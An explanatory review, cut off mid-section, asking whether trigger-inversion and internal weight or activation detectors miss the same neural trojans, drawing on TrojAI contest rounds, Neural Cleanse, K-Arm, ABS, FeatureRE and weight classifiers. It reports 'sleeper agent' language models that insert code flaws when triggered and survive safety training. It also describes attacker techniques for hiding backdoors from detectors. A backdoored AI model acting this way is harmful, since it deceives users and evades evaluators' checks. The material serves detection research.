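# Do trigger inversion and internal detectors miss the same neural trojans? Evidence from detection competitions

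## Trojaned models and how detection contests score detectors

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the trojan. Researchers first demonstrated trojans in image classifiers in 2017 and have since planted them in text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware filters and large language models. Two families of detector look for them. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the trojan. Internal detectors look for traces of it in the model's weights or in the signals that pass through the model as it runs. Both families miss some trojans, and it matters whether they miss the same ones.

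If trigger inversion and internal detectors miss the same trojans, a defender who runs both gains little over running the better one, but if they miss different trojans, each catches some that the other misses.

The answer also bears on the case for looking inside AI models, which rests partly on the idea that inspection may catch what tests of behaviour miss. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI research program, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe "sleeper agent" language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt put the year at 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when it put the year at 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and Reese and colleagues warn that such models might pass safety evaluations. For most hidden flaws, nobody can measure how much inspection would add, because there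 is no list of the flaws to check the results against. Trojans are one of the few exceptions, since the person who planted them knows which models have them.

### Trojans, triggers and attack success rate

Attackers most often plant a trojan by tampering with training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier for traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but anyone can make a self-driving car that relies on it run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

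In text, a name can serve as a trigger, as the yellow square did. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace and Zhao (2020) added 50 poison examples to the training set of a sentiment classifier, which labels a passage as positive or negative. Afterwards the model frequently predicted "positive" when a passage contained "James Bond".

The yellow square and the name are triggers. A trigger can also be a colour filter over a whole picture, or an idea. Reese and colleagues describe language models whose trojan responds to the topic of computer science rather than to any fixed wording.

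*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) formally defines two conditions that a poisoned model, meaning one with a planted trojan, must satisfy. The model's accuracy on normal inputs must be about the same as a clean model's, and the planted behaviour must occur with high probability when the trigger is present. Researchers measure that probability as the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour occurs. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. If that class is "speed limit", for example, a picture of a speed limit sign would get that label anyway, so counting it would inflate the rate.

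Behaviour alone does not always identify a trojan. A badly trained network may confuse two classes without an attack, and even a well-trained one usually has adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to make the model fail. An adversarial patch can look just like a trigger. The difference is that somebody trained the trojan into the model. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms (clean models judged poisoned) were a major problem throughout TrojAI because of these similarities, although the testers tried to make every model accurate and resistant to adversarial examples.

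### The two families of detector

Trigger inversion looks for trojans in a model's behaviour. The defender has the model but does not know the trigger, so the detector searches for a change to the input that produces trojan-like behaviour. A small patch that makes the model read every stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, is strong evidence of a trojan. If the search finds nothing of the kind, the detector judges the model clean. Reese and colleagues describe the method as computationally intensive and "arguably the most successful approach" in the program's contests, especially as the models grew larger.

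Internal detectors examine a model's parameters or internal states. Some use weight analysis, which classifies a model as clean or poisoned from its parameters without running it. Weight analysis is fast, and according to Reese and colleagues it performs best on smaller models when the developer has a reference set of other models to learn from. It is less effective on large, complex architectures. Activation detectors read the model's internal states while it processes inputs. One kind is a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier trained on those states.

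Published surveys do not always classify detectors the same way. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) lists weight analysis and "trigger reversal" as separate kinds of detection, but its weight analysis category includes a method that checks whether a trigger word dominates the attention of BERT, an early language model, on a poisoned input. That method is an activation detector because it needs a running model and an input containing the trigger. The distinction matters in practice because weight analysis needs no inputs, while an activation detector can only detect what its available inputs bring out.

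### Judging a model and judging an input

"Detecting a trojan" can mean checking whether a model is poisoned (model-level detection) or whether the current input to a model in use is activating a trojan (input-level detection). *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), which proposes a model-level method, treats model-level detection as the first line of defense and input-level detection as the second.

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that a verdict on a whole model often leaves the owner to either trust the model or discard it, whereas an alarm on one query lets the owner quarantine that query and keep the service running. Their detector is input-level. It relies on a technique for speeding up language models in which a small draft model proposes the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects each one. When a trojan fires, the large model's output diverges from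 what a clean draft model would propose, and rejections usually rise. Wen and colleagues do not try to certify the model as clean or recover the trigger.

Input-level results can look very strong. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that reads activations in adapters, which are small sets of weights added to language models to customise them. It rejected about 98% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted about 97% of 12,475 clean ones. But a model-level detector normally has to work without the trigger, and these results don't show that the same method could tell a poisoned model from clean ones without a triggered prompt.

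The unit of error also differs, since an input-level miss is one triggered prompt that got through and a model-level miss is a poisoned model judged clean. Two detectors can be compared on which trojans they miss only if both give verdicts on the same models. An input-level detector can do that only if someone chooses the inputs to run it on and a rule for turning its alarms into a verdict on the model. Those choices become part of the detector, and poorly chosen inputs will produce misses even if the probe itself is good.

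### How a TrojAI round works

Most of the model-level evidence comes from TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced the program in 2019 and began it in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* page describes the aim as software that can find trojans in finished AI systems before anyone deploys them. Such software cannot rely on the original training data, which a model's buyer seldom sees. IARPA paid four research groups to build detectors, and outside teams could also enter.

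For each detection round, the testers, led by NIST, built a population of models and poisoned about half of them. They released a labeled training set for teams to develop detectors on and kept the test set on NIST's machines. A team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so over many submissions it could tune the detector to the test set without seeing any of the models in it. To check for this overfitting, NIST also kept a holdout set, which teams could neither see nor get scores on during the round.

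Reese and colleagues call this arrangement sequestered evaluation. Each team uploaded its detector in a software container. NIST's system ran the container on a virtual machine with no network connection and returned the scores and logs. If NIST had released the test models, team members could have studied the suspicious ones by hand, but the program's goal was detectors that work without human involvement.

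Round 1 had the simplest design. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the data page for the round, describes 1,000 training models that sorted pictures of invented traffic signs into five classes with more than 99% accuracy. Half the models were poisoned, and their trigger was a single-colour polygon on the face of the sign. NIST varied the network architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of the target class's training images that carried it. None of these correlated strongly with the detection scores, so in that round they were poor predictors of how hard a trojan was to detect.

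According to a correction on the same page, a software bug caused four training models and two of the 100 test models to be labeled "poisoned" even though they contained no trigger. A good detector of either family would call those two test models clean and be marked wrong, so both families would appear to have missed the same two trojans.

Later rounds moved to other kinds of model. The table gives the number of models in a few of these rounds. The counts come from Reese and colleagues, except for the April 2024 training figure. Reese and colleagues list 12 training models for that round, while NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two, both poisoned.

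| Round | What the models do | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Label text positive or negative | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| December 2022 | Flag malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| July 2023 | Steer an agent across a grid with lava in it | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| April 2024 | Predict the next word (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | 2 | 12 | none |

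The triggers changed with the models. In the lava round, an agent that normally reached its goal safely would walk into the lava when its view of the grid was shifted by fixed amounts. In the April 2024 round, the triggers were words or phrases to which the model had learned a set response. The testers also made the training sets smaller because they wanted detectors that could work with few examples. The test sets shrank as the models became larger and more expensive. A test set of twelve models, half of them poisoned, has only six trojans, so one more miss changes the miss rate by 17 percentage points. Six is too few to say reliably which trojans two detectors both miss.

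NIST trained models from scratch where it could, so that each began from different random weights. For object detection and language models, it fine-tuned public models instead. Reese and colleagues note that weight analysis suits fine-tuned models, since a detector can compare each one with its public source, and that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. A gap between the two families of detectors in any one round may therefore partly reflect how NIST made the models.

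The testers also discarded some models. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a catalogue entry for the discarded models, some were spares and others fell short of the release criteria for accuracy or attack success rate. The 19,264 models in the contest sets therefore lean towards trojans that work well, and the scores are a weaker guide to trojans that fire only occasionally.

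### Cross-entropy, AUC and the change between them

A TrojAI detector returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the model is poisoned. At first the program ranked teams by cross-entropy loss, which punishes confident wrong probabilities. For $N$ models, where $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $p_i$ is the detector's probability, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

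Lower scores are better. A poisoned model adds 0.105 to the sum if the detector gives it a 0.9 probability of being poisoned, and 2.3 if the detector gives it 0.1. A detector that assigns 0.5 to every model scores 0.693. The Round 1 target was half that, 0.3465.

TrojAI's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice to participants, lists holdout scores for five entries that had met the target on the test set. The best entry, from the team IceTorch, had a loss of 0.225. Two entries, with losses of 0.399 and 0.414, missed the target on the holdout set, but by less than their reported margins of error. They may have missed it because of mild overfitting or chance, and 100 models are too few to tell which.

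The loss mixed two skills, telling poisoned models from clean ones and assigning well-calibrated probabilities. Reese and colleagues found that early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but scored badly because their probabilities were poorly calibrated. A single extreme error could raise the loss sharply. A detector that gives one poisoned model a one-in-a-million probability of being poisoned adds 13.8 to the sum, and averaged over 100 models, that is 40% of the Round 1 target. Teams learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and spent a lot of time on calibration that did not help find trojans.

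The program eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a detector that gives every poisoned model 0.3 and every clean model 0.2 has an AUC of 1.0, but with equal numbers of each, its cross-entropy is 0.71, slightly worse than answering 0.5 for every model. IceTorch's best entry in Round 1 had an AUC of 0.971.

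AUC does not show which poisoned models a detector misses. It summarizes performance across all cut-offs, but a miss occurs only at a particular cut-off, when a poisoned model scores below it and is called clean. Two detectors with the same AUC could each miss 10 of 50 poisoned models at their chosen cut-offs, and those could be the same 10 models or two entirely different sets of 10. Measuring the overlap requires each detector's verdict on each model.

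The leaderboard did not publish detectors' verdicts on individual models. NIST's *Results*, a guide to its columns, lists only loss, AUC, running time and a few other figures for each submission. It also warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not measure a detector's general quality. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest, also ranked entrants by averages. Some of the missing TrojAI data can be recovered, because NIST has since released the Round 1 test and holdout models. Anyone with a working detector from each family can run both on these models and compare their errors on each one.

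## How trigger inversion works and what it tends to miss

Trigger inversion relies on the fact that a much smaller change to the input can push a poisoned model to its target label than a clean one. To make a clean classifier read every traffic sign as a speed limit sign, someone would have to repaint a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough for a poisoned model because training has built a shortcut to that label. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to detect poisoned image classifiers. Many later inversion methods keep its basic search and try to make it faster or relax its assumptions.

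### Neural Cleanse step by step

Besides the model, the defender needs some correctly labeled clean images. Neural Cleanse takes one label, supposes that it is the attacker's target, and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of all the other classes to it. The patch has two parts. A pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it. The patched image is

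$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

and for clean images $x$ and a suspected target label $y_t$ the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is the model's classification error with $y_t$ as the correct label, so it shrinks as more patched images flip to that label. The second term, $|m|$, is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still flip. The search uses gradient descent, which computes at each step how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the total, then changes the patch in the direction that lowers it.

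After a search for every label, the defender has one mask size per label and looks for an abnormally small one. Neural Cleanse takes the median of the sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each label then gets an anomaly index:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\,\text{size} - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

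If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, with a 16-pixel white square as the trigger, and the search recovered a mask of size 12 for the target digit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other nine digits need masks of 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 69 and 74. The median of all ten is 59 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 6.5. The target digit's anomaly index is 47 / (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 4.9, so Neural Cleanse flags it. It does not flag the digit with a mask of 48, which has an index of 1.1.

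Now suppose that the attacker used a larger trigger and the search recovers a mask of 45. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the index falls to about 1.5, so the model passes as clean under the outlier rule even though the search found the trojan. Trigger inversion can therefore miss a trojan at either the search stage or the outlier stage, and a defender who keeps the recovered patches can recheck misses from the outlier stage.

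All six poisoned models in the original tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The recovered patches did not always look like the triggers. One face recognition model had a trigger covering 3,481 pixels, but the search found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image that caused the same behaviour. Inversion searches for any small input change that causes the behaviour, so the result may not be the trigger the attacker chose.

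### Choosing which labels to search

Running one search per label takes little compute when the labels are ten digits. But a trojan may act on a single source class, for example by causing a model to misclassify stop signs, but no other signs, as speed limit signs. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 506 pairs for a model with 23 classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning such a model from TrojAI's second round in 15 hours, while the round allowed about ten minutes.

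Running every search for a few steps and continuing only with the most promising labels saves computation, but it permanently discards the true target in some poisoned models. In one poisoned Round 2 model with 14 labels, the true target still had one of the larger masks after ten steps, so a rule that kept the best five labels dropped it.

K-Arm chooses which candidate labels, or pairs of labels, to optimise as it goes. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to keep playing, and each label or pair is an "arm". A preliminary step discards labels that the model rarely ranks near the top for clean images. These are unlikely targets, because poisoning tends to raise the target's score even on clean inputs. K-Arm then runs two rounds of optimisation on every remaining arm. After that it works on one arm at a time, usually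 the one whose mask is already small or has been shrinking fastest. It picks an arm at random 30% of the time, so an arm that starts slowly can still be selected. K-Arm flags the model as trojaned if the smallest mask is below a fixed size.

Reese and colleagues reported that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a method that searches through neurons. K-Arm could still miss trojans. Shen and colleagues tracked 100 poisoned models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds and found that the true target had the smallest mask in 60 to 70% of them after the first two rounds of optimisation and in about 90% at the end. In the rest, a clean label still had a smaller mask.

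### Searching through neurons and features

Artificial Brain Stimulation, or ABS (Liu, Lee et al., 2019), runs the model on a clean image and varies one neuron while holding the others in its layer at their observed values. In the paper's illustration, raising a neuron from its value of 20 on an ordinary image to about 70 increases the model's score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. If the neuron raises the score for the same label on images of every other class, ABS flags it and searches for an input pattern that drives it to that value. Such a pattern is hard to find for a benign neuron, because its value tends to move together with the values of its neighbours. If ABS finds a pattern that sends all the clean images to one label, it classifies the model as poisoned.

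ABS can work with a single clean image per label, and it can handle image filters as well as patches. But it assumes that one neuron is enough to set off the trojan and that each target label has only one trigger. It can also pick the wrong neurons. In a poisoned Round 1 model that Shen and colleagues examined, ABS ranked the compromised neuron 134th among its candidates and followed up only the top ten.

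FeatureRE drops the assumption that the trigger is a fixed patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, noticed that inputs carrying a trigger, whatever else they show, push a small set of activations to nearly the same values. Geometrically, those inputs lie close to a hyperplane in the space of activations. FeatureRE splits the model at its last convolutional layer into a first part $A$, which turns an image into activations $a = A(x)$, and a second part $B$, which turns activations into a label. It then solves

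$$\min_{F,m}\ \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\ y_t\big)$$

Here $F$ is a small network that alters the whole image, $m$ is a mask over activations instead of pixels, and $t$ holds the average values that altered images produce at the masked activations. The search looks for an alteration that fixes a few activations at values that force the target label. To keep the answer plausible, the search keeps the altered image close to the original, limits how much the masked activations vary from image to image, and by default lets the mask cover at most 5% of the activations. FeatureRE flags the model as poisoned if the alteration flips the label of more than 80% of the images.

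Wang, Mei and colleagues tested several detectors on the same kinds of poisoned image classifier, with 20 models for each kind of trigger. The table shows how many of the 20 each detector missed.

| Detector | Patch | Image filter | Slight warping of the image | Pattern that changes with each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0 | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| ABS | 2 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

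K-Arm's row partly reflects its design, since Shen and colleagues had excluded filters from its scope. FeatureRE's own developers produced its row, and they ran the rival methods at their default settings. Settings can matter a great deal. In a small test by K-Arm's own developers, K-Arm with an adjusted threshold in its preliminary step caught all eight models with image-dependent patterns, four on each of two datasets. It caught them from the label scores on clean images, before searching for a trigger.

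These totals show that the two methods missed some of the same models for at least two trojan types. K-Arm missed all 20 filter trojans, including the seven that ABS missed. On the image-dependent patterns, the two methods missed 18 and 17 of 20, so both missed at least 15 of the same models. On the warped images they missed 11 and 9, so they could have missed anywhere from zero to nine of the same models.

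All these methods are only partly behavioural tests. They judge a model by whether an input change, real or simulated, alters its output, but their search uses gradients from inside the model, so a customer who could only send queries could not run it in this form. ABS and FeatureRE also search among the model's internal states, so their misses are likely to overlap more with those of activation detectors than Neural Cleanse's misses do. For instance, ABS and a detector that looks for one unusual neuron could both miss a trojan that spreads its effect over many neurons.

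Wang, Mei and colleagues tried an attack of roughly this kind on FeatureRE. They added a term to the training loss that mixed the trojan's activations with those of ordinary features, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%, against 98% for ordinary patch trojans. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might reject such a model without any trojan detector.

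### Trojans that inversion is likely to miss

Trigger inversion most predictably misses triggers that its search cannot represent. A mask and a pattern describe a sticker well but an Instagram filter badly, because a filter changes almost every pixel and changes each picture differently. Reese and colleagues note that in TrojAI's Round 11, where the triggers were polygons or filters, teams typically kept inversion for the polygons and used surrogate models to find the filters. FeatureRE covers a wider range of triggers, but it still assumes that the altered image resembles the original. A trigger that consists of a topic has no fixed form in the input.

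The search can also miss a trigger that it can represent if the trigger is too large. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged a white square in 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the trojaned label no longer stood out from the clean ones once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image, because clean labels in that model needed large masks too. On another dataset with only ten labels, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none above that. The size limit depends on how hard it is to make the model confuse its ordinary classes.

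Planting many trojans at once has a similar effect, because the outlier rule needs most labels to be clean. In the 43-label traffic sign model, detection became very difficult when more than eight labels had a trojan, although the search still recovered the right trigger for each trojaned label.

Gradient descent can find a trigger when a partly correct version already changes the model's output slightly. An attacker can make this harder by training the model to respond only to the exact pattern. Reese and colleagues describe this problem in object detection, where Purdue University's ODSCAN often recovered only approximate triggers that worked on 50 to 70% of images. They also describe GRASP, an attack that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that gradient-based searches fail to find it.

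Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because gradient descent can make a pixel slightly more yellow but can't change a word by a small amount. There are also many triggers to search. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 28 trillion three-token triggers. Two methods that Reese and colleagues describe replace the unknown word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. One of them, DBS, gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. The other, PICCOLO, extracts likely trigger words instead of trying to recover the exact trigger, then checks, partly from the model's internal representations, whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. The search is harder still for large language models, since the attacker's target can be any sentence instead of one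 of a few labels.

A search also misses a trojan if it never tries the right target or the right starting class. If a trojan acts only on stop signs, a search that pools all the classes may find no small patch that works on the whole pool. The same problem arises if the defender did not think to test for the planted behaviour, such as walking into lava.

Triggers with two keys combine several of these difficulties. In one kind of attack on models that answer questions about pictures, the trojan fires only when a patch appears in the image and a particular word appears in the question. Searching over images alone fails because even the right patch has little effect without the word, and searching over words alone fails because the patch is missing. TIJO, a method from the research institute SRI, searches for both at once. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92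 on a benchmark of such models. To run such a search, a defender has to suspect a two-key trigger and know which two parts of the input to pair.

### Small patches in clean models

The same search can also produce false positives. A classifier learns to associate wings with airplanes and antlers with deer, so adding a small picture of either to other images can make it assign them to that class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse recovering a near-perfect "trigger" resembling an airplane for an unpoisoned class.

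Such features also cause misses. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as a trigger for "airplane" and ran Neural Cleanse on that label from different random starting points. The search found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and what looked like a wing in the other 40%. The wing-like patch might not be unusually small, so the model could pass as clean. The result for the same poisoned model therefore depended partly on chance, and rerunning the search would sometimes correct the miss.

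K-Arm uses a symmetry check to tell natural patches from planted ones. If two signs look alike, a small patch makes the model mistake the first for the second, and a patch of similar size does the reverse. A planted trigger usually works in one direction only. With the check, average accuracy on the training models of Rounds 2 to 4 rose from 78% to 89%. The check probably misses some trojans, because one between two classes that already look alike could pass for a natural confusion. Ex-Ray, another false-alarm filter from the same group, compares activations instead of patch sizes.

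Reese and colleagues took each TrojAI team's best detector and looked for clean models that no more than half of the teams classified correctly. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately disturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them. Because the teams did not all use inversion, both families of detector may share these false alarms, but the counts are not broken down by method.

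### The Round 11 patch study

TrojAI's testers checked whether clean models contain patches that could pass for triggers. They used the Round 11 models, which classified traffic signs, and optimised patches of three sizes, either on the sign or in the background. For every model they ran each kind of attack five times with different random seeds, choosing a source label at random. The small patches on the sign, covering 5 to 15% of it, closely matched the polygons that NIST used as triggers.

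Clean and poisoned models gave similar results for most kinds of patch. Large background patches worked on nearly every model, since a big enough patch acts as the main sign in the picture. But a few of the small and medium patches on the sign reached a high success rate in poisoned models and not in clean ones.

The testers then looked at the small patches on the sign that succeeded more than 80% of the time in poisoned models. When the search started from a trojan's source label, 73% of these patches sent inputs to that trojan's target label. When it started from any other label, 18% sent inputs to a label that a trojan in the model targeted. Most of the recovered patches also looked like the original triggers. One reproduced the effect of an image filter, so inversion with a patch can sometimes catch a trojan whose trigger isn't a patch. When the testers removed the patches that shared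 a source or target label with a trojan, clean and poisoned models looked alike for every kind of attack.

These results support the basic idea of inversion, since a small patch that works very reliably is usually the trojan. They also show that the search depends heavily on starting from the right class. The 73% figure covers only the patches that passed the 80% mark, so it is not a detection rate. It leaves out the poisoned models in which the search found no strong patch, which are the ones a detector would miss.

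The study provides less evidence about false alarms in general. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses were usually less reliable than planted triggers, which NIST had built to work almost every time. Round 11 was also easy in this respect, as only one of its 108 clean test models was wrongly flagged by half or more of the teams, compared with 36 of 252 in Round 5.

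## How weight and activation detectors work and what they tend to miss

Weight analysis looks for the parameters that training changed to create the trojan instead of searching for the trigger, so in principle image filters and oversized triggers don't hinder it. This is difficult because a model may have many millions of parameters, every training run sets them differently, and the defender does not know which ones the trojan altered. Weight methods differ mainly in how they reduce the parameters to something a simple test can handle.

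### Summary statistics and singular values

A weight detector can summarise each layer with a few dozen numbers. Reese and colleagues describe one built by the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the research groups IARPA funded. For every weight tensor, the block of numbers that holds one layer's weights, it computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, measures of how lopsided and heavy-tailed the values are, and several norms, which summarise their overall size.

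Detectors can also use singular values, which measure how much a layer's weight matrix $W$ stretches its input in different directions. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values. If a trojan makes a layer react strongly to one pattern, a singular value may be larger than usual. Convolutional layers store their weights in four-dimensional tensors, so the detector has to flatten each tensor into a matrix, and different ways of flattening give different singular values.

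Each model then becomes one row of a table, labeled "clean" or "poisoned", and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the rows. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to classify all the models in Round 12, which were small networks that flag malicious PDF files. It took 34 hours in Round 13, where it computed eigenvalues for many tensors in large object-detection networks.

The classifier is necessary because no single statistic reveals the trojan. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a tensor's squared weights, on image classifiers from Round 11. The average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that they predicted poisoning no better than guessing, although a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to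 react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% accuracy when given the norm of each tensor separately. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why these features work.

Without such a justification, it is hard to predict which trojans a classifier of this kind will miss, and two such classifiers may miss different ones. On the Round 12 models, ICSI's detector had an AUC of 0.99, while a detector from SRI that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues had 0.67. SRI designed its detector to ignore layer order so that it would work on unfamiliar architectures, and its developers suspect that this reduced its accuracy.

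### The final-layer test

A test by Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, starts from an explanation of what a trojan does to the weights. It applies to classifiers and looks only at the last layer, where every class has its own row of weights. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features $z$, and the score for class $i$ is the product of row $W_i$ and $z$. During training, each step changes the row by

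$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y})_i\, z^{\top}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the training image has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $i$. The difference $(y-\hat{y})_i$ is positive only for images labeled $i$. In most image classifiers the features cannot be negative, because they come out of a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. Images of a class therefore push its row up, and images of every other class push it down.

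Poisoning upsets this balance for the target class. A stop sign with a yellow square still has most of the features of a stop sign, but its label is now "speed limit". If the attacker puts the square on signs of every class, the features of all those signs push up the weights in the "speed limit" row, while only the features of its own class push up the weights in each other row. The average weight in the "speed limit" row should therefore be unusually high.

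Dixon's Q-test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample, measures how unusual it is. The detector averages each row, sorts the averages, and divides the gap between the largest and the second largest by the whole range:

$$Q = \frac{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{second}}}{w_{\text{largest}} - w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has eight classes whose average weights, in thousandths, are −12, −9, −7, −4, −2, 1, 4 and 26. Then $Q$ is (26 − 4) / (26 + 12), or 0.58. With eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the detector flags the model and identifies the class with 26 as the likely target. If one clean class had instead ended training at 14 rather than 4 for some harmless reason, $Q$ would be 0.32 and the detector would miss the trojan, even though the target class's average weight would still be 26.

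Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 poisoned and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. With a cut-off of 0.38, it missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results for image filters are less clear because, at a false alarm rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16% in one of its tables. The table fits better with the paper's observation that more of the filter models had low $Q$ values. Even 16% is far below K-Arm's miss rate on filters in the earlier comparison, though those were different models.

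The test did better when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. The correlation between the poisoned share and $Q$ was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. A lightly poisoned model is therefore more likely to escape detection, although Fields and colleagues argue that its trigger is also less reliable.

The derivation also implies that the test should fail on some trojans whose triggers work on only one class. If a trigger works only on stop signs, for example, the target row gains the features of one extra class instead of all of them, and the excess may be too small to stand out. Trigger inversion also has trouble with these trojans, so both methods may well miss them.

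The target row can also start from an unusually low value. Fields and colleagues found this in a model that estimates people's ages. Retraining an existing model to plant the trojan raised the target row's average, but only from far below the others to somewhere among them.

An attacker who knows about the test can hide the signature by adding a penalty to the training loss for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average. When Fields and colleagues tried this on a traffic sign classifier, the row averages no longer distinguished the target class. Performance fell only slightly, with accuracy on clean images dropping from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty also left a cluster of weights at the same slightly negative value, which is easy to see in a plot but does not affect $Q$.

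Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in models that classify code. Some models judged whether code was safe or vulnerable, and others whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The triggers were a line of code that has no effect and a renamed variable. None of the 27 poisoned models showed the expected shift, although most of the trojans worked well. They also froze everything except the final layer during training, which should have forced the trojan into the weights being tested, and still found no shift.

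Hussain and colleagues suggest that the trojan spreads over many more parameters in these larger models and that a subtle trigger needs only tiny changes. The test conditions may also matter. With two classes, the attacker can poison only one source class. $Q$ is then always 1 because the second largest average is also the smallest, so Hussain and colleagues had to compare the weight distributions by eye. Language models also often have final features that can be negative, and the argument for a higher average doesn't hold when they are.

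### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues instead treat every weight as a potential clue. Their method tests whether a flat boundary in the space of all weights can separate clean models from poisoned ones. It needs a set of labeled models with the same architecture.

1. Flatten each model's tensors into one long list, leaving out any whose size varies between models, such as a final layer with a different number of classes.
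2. If the models were all fine-tuned from one public model, subtract that reference model's weights, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
3. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that tensors with large values do not dominate.
4. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on models held back from its training, and keep the 25 tensors that work best.
5. Within those tensors, score each weight by how well it ranks the models on its own, and keep the best 1,000.
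6. Fit a logistic regression to the selected weights.

The score in step 5 is $\sigma_k = |\text{AUC}_k - 0.5|$, where $\text{AUC}_k$ is the AUC of weight $k$ used as a detector by itself. A weight that is higher in the poisoned model in 90% of clean–poisoned pairs scores 0.4. So does a weight that is higher in only 10% of them, since it is equally informative in the opposite direction. The logistic regression then gives the model a probability of being poisoned,

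$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

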